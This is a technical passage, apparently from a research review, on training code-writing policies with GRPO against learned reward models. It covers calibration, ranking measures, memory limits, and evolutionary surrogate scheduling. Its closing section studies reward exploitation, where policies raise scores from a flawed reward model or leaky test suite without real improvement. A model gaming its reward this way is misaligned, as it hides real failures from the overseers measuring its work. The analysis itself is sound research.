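where TPR is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts and FPR the share of incorrect ones that it accepts. Above zero, the policy learns. Below zero, wrong answers take over. Gupta and Joshi give the reason in terms of GRPO: subtracting the group average removes the constant part of the errors, and what remains is the true signal multiplied by $J$. A verifier that accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.5 and provides half the signal.

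For graded scores, a rough counterpart is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the official scores within a group. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average product of the two sets of advantages equals this correlation. If the reward model's errors are unrelated to anything the policy can learn, the gradient from its scores is the official gradient multiplied by this correlation, plus noise.

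This affects how much alternation can speed up training. The earlier limits on the speed-up, 2.07 for the Phi policy and 1.13 for Qwen, assumed that a step scored by the reward model is as useful as one scored by the official verifier. If it is only 56 per cent as useful, a figure taken from the refreshed model's Spearman correlation, the limits fall to about 1.2 and 0.63. Training Qwen would then be slower than with official scores alone, even if the reward model took no time to run. A larger learning rate could recover some of the loss but would add noise. However, 0.56 measures agreement across the whole test set, and agreement within a group of near-identical scripts is likely to be lower.

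All of this assumes that errors are random, but an average can hide errors that are not. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies against test suites that let some wrong programs through. Wrong programs did not become more common overall, which is what the theory predicts for $J$ above zero. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that a researcher could have identified in advance without running any code.

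### SWE-RM: picking the best attempt is a weak test

A common way to test a reward model is to generate several attempts at a problem, submit the one it scores highest, and measure how much the success rate rises. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found that this test can be badly misleading. Its reward models judge coding agents that repair software bugs. Each model reads a whole rollout and the proposed repair, and its score is the probability it assigns to the answer "yes, this fixes the bug". Unit tests serve as the official verifier.

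Two early versions, A and B, did about equally well on the usual test, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

Shum and colleagues explain the difference with two further measures. One is AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a randomly chosen successful rollout outscores a randomly chosen failed one. A's AUC was 0.764 and B's was 0.669. Picking the best attempt depends only on which rollout ranks first, but GRPO uses every score in the group. A reward model can usually rank a successful rollout first and still misorder the rest, and every failed rollout that outscores a successful one pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

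Their AUC has a weakness as a test for GRPO because it pools rollouts from all 500 problems, 32 per problem. A model that could recognize easy problems but not judge repairs at all would score above 0.5, since easy problems have more successes. It would provide no signal within a GRPO group, where every rollout attempts the same problem.

The second measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which concerns calibration in the statistical sense. The tester sorts rollouts into bins by score, usually ten, and compares the average score in each bin, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, with the share that succeeded, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of rollouts in each bin:

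$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose half of the rollouts score about 0.9 but only 60 per cent of them succeed, while the other half score 0.2 and 20 per cent succeed. The gaps between score and success rate are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is their average, 0.15. Version A had an ECE of 0.077, and version B had 0.210.

Shum and colleagues argue that a perfectly calibrated score gives, on average, the same policy update as the true outcome. This isn't true in general, because a constant score can be perfectly calibrated and still produce no update. Calibration removes one kind of distortion only if the model can also tell good rollouts from bad ones.

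Calibration matters less when the algorithm rescales the scores within each group. Shum and colleagues trained with a variant of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shift or scaling of a group's scores. Rescaling does not correct uneven distortions, such as scoring most successful rollouts close together near the top. Calibration matters more when the trainer skips the division or adds the reward model's score to an official one, because the scale of the model's scores then determines how much weight they get.

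The comparison between A and B can't show which property caused the collapse. Both models learned from 20,000 rollouts, but A's training data had two successes for every failure, while B's had four failures for every success. A's rollouts also came from several policies and data sources, while B's were all off-policy and from one source. A separate experiment suggests that the balance of successes and failures mainly affects calibration. For the smaller of two policies, moving from two successes per failure to one success per eight failures raised the ECE from 0.080 to 0.349 but lowered the AUC only from 0.805 to 0.778. The success rate of the top-scored rollout fell only from 62.0 to 60.2 per cent.

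Shum and colleagues trained the final version of SWE-RM on about 100,000 rollouts. They trained the same policy with four different rewards and tested each resulting model on five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with both unit tests and SWE-RM scored 54.8 per cent, compared with 51.8 per cent for the one trained with unit tests alone.

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
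|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Unit tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests on these benchmarks, which is encouraging for reward-model phases. On SWE-bench Verified, though, it led to faster progress at first but weaker results later. The last row is a warning against judging a reward model only by how well it picks winners. But that model was trained on just 5,000 rollouts and also had a lower AUC, so calibration is again not the only possible explanation.

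The combined reward is 1 plus the reward model's score for a successful rollout, the score alone for a failed one, and the score minus 0.5 for an unfinished one. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, a failed rollout can never receive more than a successful one. Errors by SWE-RM can only affect the order among rollouts with the same test result and the size of the gaps between rewards. In a phase that uses the reward model alone, its errors can also place a failed rollout above a successful one.

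The experiments also compared sources of training rollouts for the reward model. For the smaller policy, data from the policy itself gave an AUC of 0.785, data from Claude Sonnet 4 gave 0.778, and a mixture gave 0.804. Off-policy data did far less harm here than in the Stanford project, probably because both kinds of data came from AI agents working on the same sort of task. The benefit of mixing is consistent with the Stanford recipe, which trained a model first on other people's solutions and then on pairs from the policy itself.

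### Spread in the scores

Other work supports the view that accuracy alone is a poor guide. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which policies trained against reward models of similar accuracy performed very differently. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains one way this can happen. It proves that a policy improves slowly when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently writes, however accurately it ranks those outputs. A less accurate model with a wider spread of scores can train the policy better. The spread also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works for one policy can be a poor choice for another. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, also notes that accuracy tests miss the spread of scores.

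The proof covers ordinary policy-gradient training. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a narrow spread of rewards would make learning noisy instead of slow. This is a particular risk for a policy as repetitive as the Stanford one.

### ForeCritic: a larger test on machine-learning programs

Lee and colleagues tested a reward model on the same kind of code as the Stanford project but with far more data. ForeCritic, a language model with nine billion parameters, reads a task description, a report on the data and two complete programs, and outputs the probability that each would get the better test score. It was trained on 5,000 pairs of programs that AI agents had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks, with each pair labelled by running both programs. On 12,438 other pairs it chose the better program 79.4 per cent of the time, up from 54.5 per cent before this training.

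Some features of the test make the result look better than it is. A program could appear in both training and test pairs, as in the Stanford split. On the 501 pairs where ForeCritic had seen neither program, accuracy was 71.5 per cent. Most of the drop from the overall figure is probably because these pairs were harder, since the untrained model also did 6.4 points worse on them. All 26 tasks appeared in training. Weighting them equally lowers overall accuracy to 72.7 per cent. The data also excluded near-ties, which are common in the rollouts of a policy that has converged on a template.

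Lee and colleagues handled sampling error more carefully than the Stanford report did. They repeatedly resampled whole tasks and recalculated the improvement each time. Because every program belongs to one task, this accounts for pairs that share a program. The improvement remained significant.

ForeCritic's probabilities are also informative, with an ECE of 0.025 before any correction. On the 38 per cent of pairs where it gave one program at least a 90 per cent chance, it was right 95.2 per cent of the time. A trainer could use these probabilities to send only uncertain cases to the official verifier. With GRPO, it would have to send whole groups, because scores from two sources may not be comparable within a group.

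The untrained version shows that a reward model can have a low ECE without being accurate. Its average confidence was 89 per cent, but it was right on 54.5 per cent of pairs, for an ECE of 0.345. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by one constant, reduced the ECE to 0.025 but left the accuracy unchanged.

Lee and colleagues used ForeCritic to guide a search, not as a training reward. Search agents normally write many programs, run each one and build on the best. When ForeCritic replaced those runs in two agents, the average time per task fell from 3,164 to 725 seconds in AIDE and from 3,711 to 497 seconds in ML-Master, and average scores stayed within 0.01 of the originals. A model that was right on only 56 per cent of pairs also saved time, but scores fell from 0.600 to 0.499 in AIDE and from 0.616 to 0.484 in ML-Master. These figures come from one run on each of ten tasks.

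SWE-RM's training runs are stronger evidence than success in search that a reward model will work in training, even though the programs in the search are closer to those in the Stanford project. A wrong judgement during search wastes an opportunity but doesn't change the model that writes the programs. During training it changes the policy, so the next batch contains more of what the reward model overrated.

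ForeCritic would also be awkward to use with GRPO because it compares two programs at a time. A group of eight scripts makes 28 pairs. At the median time of 1.2 seconds per comparison, judging them one after another would take about 34 seconds, compared with 62 seconds to run eight of the Qwen policy's scripts. In a small test on 91 new pairs, ForeCritic changed its choice on 22 of them when the two programs swapped places. Judging every pair in both orders would take about 67 seconds, longer than running the scripts.

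### Calibration while the policy changes

The static tests above used a fixed set of rollouts. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured a frozen reward model throughout a training run. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on maths problems for 100 steps of GRPO. The reward was the probability that an answer was correct, according to a much larger model that their company, FuturixAI, had built. Before training, they fitted two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that turn the model's raw probability $p$ into a better calibrated reward:

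$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

The fit used 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, and the reward stayed fixed after that. The problems had known answers, so Agnihotri and Kapoor could check the reward on all 25,600 rollouts of the run.

The calibration held up on the policy's own rollouts, with an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge built from the same language model without the extra training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for the whole run, with no sign of exploitation. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent. Training on the correct answers gave 76.9 per cent, and a random reward gave 72.8 per cent.

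The experiment provides much less support for calibration as the reason. Training with the judge that had twice the calibration error still gave a policy that scored 75.5 per cent, and the 1.3-point difference is within the noise. This version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so calibration was more likely to matter than in the standard version. Both judges separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUCs of 0.956 and 0.943, and that may have been enough. In 57 per cent of groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, which left the better judge little room to help.

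Calibration failed when the problems became harder. In a second run on problems that the policy mostly got wrong, the average reward was 0.28, but only 17 per cent of answers were correct. AUC was still 0.89. The two fitted numbers came from problems of mixed difficulty and did not suit this harder set. The same could happen during a training run if the success rate changes a lot, as it did in the Stanford student's Phi run.

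The model was also weak on code. In a test without training, only 74 per cent of the programs it scored above 0.9 were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to reading code without running it, which can miss the unusual input that makes a program fail. Refitting with 100 labelled programs lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. The training results come from one run per reward, on maths only, with a reward model about 15 times as large as the policy. A small reward model judging competition scripts may therefore do worse.

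### A checklist

The following list combines these results and is not an established standard. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and none of the studies gives a minimum acceptable ranking accuracy.

1. Test on fresh rollouts from the current policy, with official scores. The Stanford model fell from 62.9 per cent on Kaggle pairs to 52.1 per cent on the policy's own.
2. Keep every rollout in the test set out of the training pairs, and calculate the error by resampling rollouts or tasks instead of pairs. ForeCritic's accuracy was 79.4 per cent overall and 71.5 per cent on pairs of unseen programs.
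3. Measure ranking inside groups, and report close pairs separately. The Stanford model ordered 72.3 per cent of easy Kaggle pairs correctly but only 55.4 per cent of hard ones.
4. Look at the whole ranking as well as the top choice. SWE-RM's versions A and B were almost equal at picking the best attempt, and one of them wrecked the policy.
5. Check how widely the scores vary within a group, and whether near-identical scripts get different scores. The proof in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* links a narrow spread to slow learning, and GRPO's rescaling can turn it into noise.
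6. Check statistical calibration if the trainer combines predicted and official scores or does not rescale groups. Always read ECE together with a ranking measure, because temperature scaling repaired the untrained ForeCritic's ECE without making a single choice more accurate.
7. Break the errors down by task, difficulty and type of solution. Averages concealed the concentrated errors in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's reward was too generous on hard problems.
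8. Run a short training trial and judge the policy by official scores, with a random reward for comparison. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, the random reward showed that the improvement did not come from the training procedure alone.
9. Repeat the tests on new rollouts during the reward-model phase, and stop if the ranking gets worse. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked every rollout, which is affordable in maths. With a slow verifier a small sample has to do, although World Model RL, another recent system, recalibrates at every step.

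## The Stanford alternating loop: its design and the run that was not completed

The student refreshed the reward model, which then ordered 69 per cent of on-policy pairs correctly, and turned to training the policy against it. The Stanford report covers this stage in one paragraph, a figure caption and a few remarks in the discussion. It has no pseudocode, settings or learning curve, so anyone repeating the experiment has to reconstruct much of it.

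### The loop as described

RM-GRPO begins once the reward model ranks the policy's own rollouts well. In the reward-model phases, the frozen model scores the rollouts that look valid. To maintain the reward model, the discussion section proposes periodically scoring a subset of on-policy rollouts with the official verifier, retraining the model on pairs of them, and trusting it only on rollouts similar to those in its recent training data.

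The pseudocode below is a reconstruction. Lines marked [report] follow the student's description, and lines marked [open] contain a choice that the report does not specify.

```
start with: policy P, official verifier V,
            reward model R trained on Kaggle pairs

repeat until the budget runs out:

  VERIFIER PHASE                                [report]
  for n_v steps:                                [open: n_v]
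      sample groups of rollouts from P
      reward = official reward from V
      update P with GRPO
      keep the scored rollouts

  REFRESH                                       [report]
  make pairs from the kept rollouts, hold some out
  retrain R on the remaining pairs with LoRA
  if R ranks the held-out pairs too poorly:     [open: threshold]
      go back to the verifier phase
  freeze R                                      [report]
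  save a copy of P                              [open]

  REWARD-MODEL PHASE                            [report]
  for n_r steps:                                [open: n_r]
      sample groups of rollouts from P
      for each rollout:
          if it looks valid:                    [open: the test]
              reward = g(score from R)          [open: g]
          else:
              reward = official reward from V   [open]
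      update P with GRPO
      also score a share q with V, as a check   [open: q]
      if R and V disagree too much:             [open: trigger]
          end the phase and refresh R
          restore the saved P if it got worse   [open: rollback rule]
```

Even the unit of alternation is slightly unclear. The student describes alternating "phases" in one place and "updates" in another. According to the figure caption, the reward model scores "some valid-looking rollouts", which could mean that the verifier and the reward model both contribute scores to the same batch.

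The test for "valid-looking" has to work without running the script, since running it is nearly all of the work that the reward model is meant to save. A program could check that the code parses, reads the data and writes a submission file, but some scripts that pass will still crash. The official reward for a crash is close to −10, but in a reward-model phase the script would get whatever score the reward model gave it. The student built the refresh pairs from official scores, so they probably contained only valid submissions. If so, the refresh did not teach the reward model to give crashing scripts low scores, and a long reward-model phase could undo some of the reliability the policy had learned.

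The official verifier could score scripts that fail the check with little compute, because most of them would crash within seconds. But then one group would contain rewards from two sources. For example, in a group of four with one crash at −9.5 and three valid scripts with official scores of 0.62, 0.63 and 0.64, GRPO gives the crash an advantage of −1.73 and the valid scripts +0.575, +0.577 and +0.580. If the reward model instead scores the three valid scripts as −1, 0 and 1, their advantages become +0.33, +0.57 and +0.81. The gap in advantage between the best and worst valid scripts is then about a hundred times as wide, which would help if the reward model's ranking were right and do harm otherwise.

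The reward model's arbitrary zero point is a worse problem. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so a reward model that gave the same scripts −13, −12 and −11 would fit its training pairs equally well. The crash at −9.5 would then be the best rollout in the group, with an advantage of +1.45, and training would make crashes more likely. The function $g$ in the pseudocode has to prevent this. It could map the reward model's scores onto the range of official scores seen in the refresh data. A simpler rule would give every rollout that fails the check a fixed reward below any score the reward model can produce.

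A policy that settles on one template makes it hard to keep the reward model up to date, unless the trainer deliberately samples more varied scripts. One step of 128 officially scored rollouts yields up to 8,128 pairs, far more than the 1,024 the student used for training and testing together, but a tied pair has no better script to learn from. The example scripts from step 100 of the main run all had the same official score. If the whole batch was like that, a verifier phase at that point would produce no usable pairs. The student could fall back on older rollouts, but the policy no longer writes scripts like those.

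### The same choice in evolutionary optimization

Engineers who design shapes by simulation faced this scheduling problem long before language models. An evolutionary algorithm makes altered copies of a population of candidate designs, scores the copies with a fitness function, and keeps the best as parents of the next generation. For a turbine blade, the fitness function may be a fluid simulation that takes hours, so engineers train a faster approximate model, often a small neural network, to predict the simulation's result. The simulation corresponds to the official verifier, the approximate model to the reward model, one design to a rollout, and one generation to a training step.

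In *A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions*, Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) studied how to use the two kinds of score together. Jin and Sendhoff's patent application, *Approximate fitness functions* (2002), presents the same framework with formulas and test results.

They first ran a search guided only by a neural network, without using the true function. They had trained the network on 600 points from an earlier search of a standard two-dimensional test function, and it had developed a false minimum near the point (1, −4), where the real function has none. The search converged there, which is the counterpart of exploiting a reward model. Adding 150 random training points removed the false minimum. In twelve dimensions, however, adding 450 random points to 1,000 existing ones did not help, even though the network fitted its training data well.

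Jin and Sendhoff then reintroduced the true function in two ways. In the first, called controlled individuals, the true function scores some designs in every generation and the network scores the rest. In the second, called controlled generations, it scores every design in some generations and none in the others. RM-GRPO's phases are a form of controlled generations.

They tested controlled individuals on twelve-dimensional functions, with twelve new designs per generation and results averaged over ten runs. When they picked the controlled designs at random, the search converged correctly only if at least nine of the twelve got true scores. Picking the designs the network rated highest worked much better. Retraining the network on the new scores during the search helped further, and true scores for about half of the designs were then enough for a good solution.

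Checking the designs the network scores highest works better because an overrated design does harm only if the algorithm selects it, and the overrated designs are near the top of the network's list. The same reasoning applies to reward models. In GRPO, a trainer could send the reward model's top-scored rollout in each group to the official verifier. The verifier's scores would be safer to use for monitoring and retraining than to mix with the reward model's scores in the group, because the two scales don't match. For the updates, controlled generations suit GRPO better, though Jin and Sendhoff preferred them because computers can score a whole generation in parallel.

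### How often to use the true score

For controlled generations, Jin and Sendhoff divide the search into cycles of $\lambda$ generations, of which $\eta$ get true scores. They warn that $\eta$ should generally exceed half of $\lambda$ when the network has false optima. To do with less where the network is good, they reset $\eta$ after every cycle according to the network's recent error:

$$\eta(k+1) = \eta_{\min} + \left\lfloor \frac{E(k)}{E_{\max}}\,(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}) \right\rfloor$$

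Here $E(k)$ is the error in cycle $k$, computed from the squared differences between true and predicted fitness, $E_{\max}$ is the largest error the user will tolerate, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The application prints the rounding around the ratio alone, which would give the minimum for any error below $E_{\max}$ and the maximum at $E_{\max}$, so the formula here rounds the product. With cycles of ten generations, a minimum of one and a maximum of eight, an error at half the tolerated level gives $1 + \lfloor 3.5 \rfloor = 4$ generations with true scores. The minimum is usually one, so that the algorithm can measure the network's error in every cycle.

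Jin and Sendhoff deliberately measure the network's error only on the designs that the search is now producing. Because the search moves in small steps, the error in the last cycle is a fair guide to the error in the next, provided that cycles are short. In retraining, they also give more weight to the designs that the search is most likely to visit next. The Stanford advice to use the reward model only on recently seen kinds of rollout follows the same logic but is not quantified.

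On a turbine blade, the mixed method ran for 185 generations and called the fluid simulation 874 times, about 39 per cent of the calls that full scoring would have needed. Ordinary search would use the same number of calls in about 73 generations. The mixed run reached a pressure loss of 0.110 and the ordinary run 0.113 (lower is better), with nearly identical outflow angles. Jin and Sendhoff put the reduction in computation time at over 30 per cent, because the mixed run had converged by about generation 120. The comparison rests on one run of each method, and the reduction is modest for a method tuned to the problem.

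A fixed schedule is simpler, but *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) explains that it can fail because the approximate model's accuracy varies during a search. In one earlier experiment, a preset frequency produced strong oscillation when the model's errors were large. A tutorial by Jin and Rasheed (2005) lists schedules that return to the true function only after the search has converged on the approximate model. This would be a poor choice for training a policy, which could exploit the reward model until it converged. Later work continued to use adaptive schedules. *Adaptive Generation-Based Evolution Control for Gaussian Process Surrogate Models* (2017) adjusts how many generations rely on the approximate model according to how well the last one performed, and Tzruia, Halperin and Sipper (2023) switch between true and approximate scores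 as the search develops.

To set RM-GRPO's phase lengths, the rule would have to use a ranking error instead of a squared error, because a reward model's scores have arbitrary units and their squared difference from the official score is meaningless. Suppose $E$ is the share of pairs in the wrong order, $E_{\max}$ is 0.5 (guessing), and each cycle has ten steps, of which between one and ten use official scores. The refreshed Stanford model got 30.7 per cent of pairs wrong, which gives $1 + \lfloor 5.5 \rfloor = 6$ official steps. The model before the refresh would need nine. With six official steps in ten, a reward model that took no time to run would speed up training for the Phi policy by a factor of about 1.26, under the earlier assumption that scoring takes 52 per cent of a step. Nobody has tested this version of the rule, but it suggests that a reward model of this quality justifies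 short reward-model phases at most.

### What the acceptance checks measured

The student got the alternating pipeline far enough to produce a report on the quality of its rewards. According to that report, the pipeline passed "basic acceptance checks", with a valid-submission rate of 0.810 and a "verifier-refresh reward source count" of 2,798 out of 3,456 traces. Each trace is presumably the log of one rollout, so at 128 rollouts per step, 3,456 traces would be exactly 27 steps.

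Dividing 2,798 by 3,456 also gives 0.810. If the valid-submission rate covers the same traces, there were between 2,798 and 2,801 valid submissions, because only those counts give a rate that rounds to 0.810. The two figures therefore probably count the same submissions, with every valid submission getting its reward from the official verifier and that source being logged as "verifier refresh". This is an inference, because the report does not define the label.

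If this reading is right, the remaining 658 traces were invalid submissions, which would have received the partial reward for progress, and the reward model scored no valid rollouts in the sample. The checks would then have covered official scoring and data collection, but not the new part of the method, an update on the frozen model's scores. If the match is a coincidence, the reward model may have scored some or all of the 658, but the report gives no information about how well it did so.

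On either reading, the figures do not measure agreement between the reward model and the verifier, because both would be the same if the reward model returned random numbers. A useful check would compare how the two rank the same rollouts within each group. The valid-submission rate is also hard to interpret by itself. It is below the main run's 90.6 per cent and well below that run's final 100 per cent, but the pipeline may have started from an earlier version of the policy or used different settings.

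### Why the runs failed

Full training repeatedly ran out of memory, and the student ran out of time before finding a fix. The report does not give the hardware, the size of the reward model, or the step at which the runs failed. It also does not specify whether memory ran out on the graphics processors (GPUs) or on the host machine, which may have had to run many competition scripts at once. The most likely explanation is that the GPUs had to hold one more model than before.

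Training needs far more memory than the size of a model suggests. *ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter for training with the Adam optimizer and mixed precision, which uses 16-bit numbers for most calculations and 32-bit numbers where accuracy matters. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same total item by item. For a policy with three billion parameters, this comes to 48 GB.

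| Item | Bytes per parameter | Memory for 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights, 16-bit | 2 | 6 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 6 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 12 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 24 GB |
| **Training state** | **16** | **48 GB** |
| Reference copy of the starting model | 2 | 6 GB |
| Generation engine's copy of the policy | 2 | 6 GB |
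| **Total before the reward model** | | **60 GB** |

The trainer needs the reference copy only if it penalizes drift from the starting model, and the report mentions no such penalty. The generation engine, separate software that produces rollouts quickly, usually keeps its own copy of the weights. It also needs a cache for the text generated so far, and this cache grows with the number and length of the rollouts. The trainer must also store activations, the intermediate results it uses to compute gradients.

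By the table's figures, a single 80 GB GPU has 20 GB left for cache and activations. In an example from Verma, full training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a generation engine on the same GPU can take around 50 GB. The 16-byte rule accounts for 27 GB of that and the engine's weights for about 3 GB, so everything else takes roughly 19 GB. If the Stanford policy also needed 19 GB for everything else, the run would fit with about 1 GB to spare.

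A frozen reward model needs comparatively little memory. *HybridFlow* (2024), the paper behind the open-source trainer veRL, notes that reward and reference models only need their weights in memory, because the trainer does not update them. Even so, a reward model with three billion parameters would take 6 GB and one with seven billion would take 14 GB, both far more than the spare gigabyte. Refreshing the reward model requires additional memory. LoRA keeps the gradients and optimizer state small, but the trainer must still store activations for the whole reward model during the refresh.

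This budget is an illustration, since the student may have had smaller GPUs or several of them. Trainers can split the training state across GPUs, and with eight, each would hold only 6 GB of it. The main GRPO run completed 100 steps with a policy of this size, so the policy and the generation engine evidently fitted on that run's hardware. This suggests that the problem was the reward model or the switching between phases. A software memory leak is also possible. Verma describes a version of one common training library whose memory use climbed until runs crashed between steps 200 and 500. Knowing the step at which the Stanford runs failed would help distinguish these causes, because a shortage of space usually shows up as soon as the reward model loads, while a leak takes time to fill the memory.

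GRPO avoids training PPO's second network, which would have needed its own 48 GB of training state if it were as large as the policy. The student gives this memory saving as the practical reason for choosing GRPO, but adding a reward model uses up part of it. DeepSeek cited the extra training resources and complexity as one reason for leaving neural reward models out of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training.

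### Making room for a reward model

The usual remedies move data off the GPU when it is idle, or move the reward model to another GPU.

Offloading uses the host machine's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower than GPU memory. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) keeps the master weights and Adam's running averages there and updates them on the CPU. For the Stanford policy this would free 36 of the 48 GB. The CPU updates them more slowly, but the system can hide the delay by applying each update one step late. The *Hybrid Engine* documentation for OpenRLHF, another open-source trainer, describes separate settings that move the reference and reward models to the CPU while the policy trains.

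Time-sharing lets several models use the same GPUs in turn. The generation engine can "sleep" during the policy update, which releases its memory, and the trainer can do the same during generation. Verma recommends the sleep mode that copies the engine's weights to the host. A more aggressive mode discards the weights, and in some versions it led to gibberish after the first reload. Verma also describes crashes that occurred when the engine could reserve 80 per cent of the GPU's memory and stopped when the limit was 60 per cent, because the lower setting left room for brief peaks in the trainer's memory use. Repeated failures like those at Stanford could have had a similarly simple cause.

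Alternation suits time-sharing. The reward model is not used during a verifier phase, so it can stay off the GPUs until the next refresh. Even in a reward-model phase, GRPO needs only one number per rollout. The student could have generated a batch and saved it to disk. The reward model could then have been loaded by itself to score the batch, followed by the trainer for the update. Repeating this at every step would be slow, but no two large models would have to share a GPU.

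Giving the reward model its own GPUs requires more hardware but can save time as well as memory. According to the *Reward Loop* page of veRL's documentation, the trainer can score each rollout as soon as it finishes only if the reward comes from a rule or the reward model has separate GPUs. *Async Reward for Diffusion Training*, from the documentation of a related trainer, VeRL-Omni, explains that when GPUs are shared, rollouts that finish early have to wait until the whole batch has been scored. The student used veRL's code, so they could have run a dedicated reward server if a GPU was free.

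Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, measured how much the placement matters at a larger scale. They used generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. On 128 GPUs, they compared three main arrangements. In the first, generation, scoring and training took turns on all the GPUs. In the second, each job had a fixed set of GPUs. In the third, their own system PivotRL, GPUs moved between the jobs as demand changed. PivotRL processed 1.81 to 2.05 times as many tokens per second as turn-taking, and 1.50 to 1.95 times as many as fixed sets.

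PivotRL's gain comes from using GPUs that would otherwise be idle. Near the end of a batch, only a few long rollouts are still running, and under turn-taking most of the cluster waits for them. With fixed sets of GPUs, the training GPUs wait for a full batch of rewards. PivotRL keeps a copy of every model in the host machines' memory, so any GPU can load the one it needs. When a GPU changes jobs, it discards its model weights and temporary data and moves the optimizer state to the host. The host's copy of the policy changes after every training step, but the reward model is frozen, so its copy never needs updating.

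Loading a model for generation or scoring took from about one second for 1.5 billion parameters to nine seconds for 122 billion, and releasing it took less than two seconds. If a swap took about as long on the Stanford student's machine, one swap per phase would add little time. But the Qwen policy's scripts ran for only 7.7 seconds on average. With all of them running in parallel, a few seconds of loading and unloading at every step would use up much of the time that the reward model was supposed to save.

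The speed-ups would probably not carry over to the Stanford project. The generative models wrote up to 20,000 tokens per judgement, whereas a Bradley-Terry model reads a script once and outputs a number, so scoring would take up far less of the GPUs' time. Zhao and colleagues also trained on mathematics and, instead of alternating the two scores, added the reward model's score to the official one for every rollout. The three arrangements were nearly identical at any given step, so placement had little effect on what the policy learned, but PivotRL reached the same accuracy in about 30 hours instead of more than 50.

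Their experiments do show that the memory problem is solvable. The largest paired a 72-billion-parameter policy with a 122-billion-parameter reward model. The Stanford run failed because of an engineering limit in one small project with little time left, so it is not evidence for or against alternation. The student reports no official score from a policy that had trained against the frozen model, so there is no result to compare with the 0.629 achieved with official scores alone.

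## Experiments in which a fixed reward model was exploited

A policy can raise its score from a frozen reward model by writing better programs or by writing programs that the model overrates. The Stanford project stopped before anyone could measure how much of each would occur. Other researchers have trained policies against fixed reward models, or against verifiers with known faults, and scored the same outputs with a better judge.

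### How errors turn into exploitation

Selection is enough to cause some exploitation. Suppose the reward model's score is the official score plus an error that averages zero. Training reinforces the rollouts with the highest scores, and a rollout is more likely to be among them if its error is positive. The reward model is therefore too generous, on average, about the rollouts that matter most. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the effect. If the official score $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, and the reward model gives $\hat X = X + Z$, then

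$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction of an apparent gain that is real equals the squared correlation between the reward model's scores and the official scores. If the reward model's errors vary as much as the official scores do, that fraction is half. With a correlation of 0.56, borrowed from the refreshed Stanford model's rank correlation, it would be about 31 per cent. Under these assumptions, the official score still rises whenever the reward model's score does, so selection alone wastes training but doesn't make the policy worse.

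Drift can make exploitation worse because, as the policy changes, it writes outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, and patterns that held in the training data may stop holding. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. A reward model for competition scripts could make the same mistake with, for example, the number of input features. The evolutionary search that converged on a neural network's false minimum failed in this way.

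GRPO's rescaling can turn tiny score differences into full-sized updates, which also causes a problem when the rollouts in a group are equally good. If four scripts all have an official score of 0.629, training on that score doesn't change the policy. But if a reward model scores them 1.02, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99, the mean is 1.00 and the standard deviation is about 0.012, so the advantages are about +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82.

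If such differences are random from group to group, the updates largely cancel and the policy changes in no consistent direction. But if the reward model slightly favours longer comments, every group pushes the policy towards longer comments, and official scores would not push it back. The Stanford policy seems especially vulnerable to this because it had converged on one template and its example scripts from step 100 all had the same official score, though no completed run tested this. Unlike drift, this problem can begin at the first step of a reward-model phase. A trainer could limit it by treating scores within some margin as ties, or by not dividing by the standard deviation.

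### Two early results

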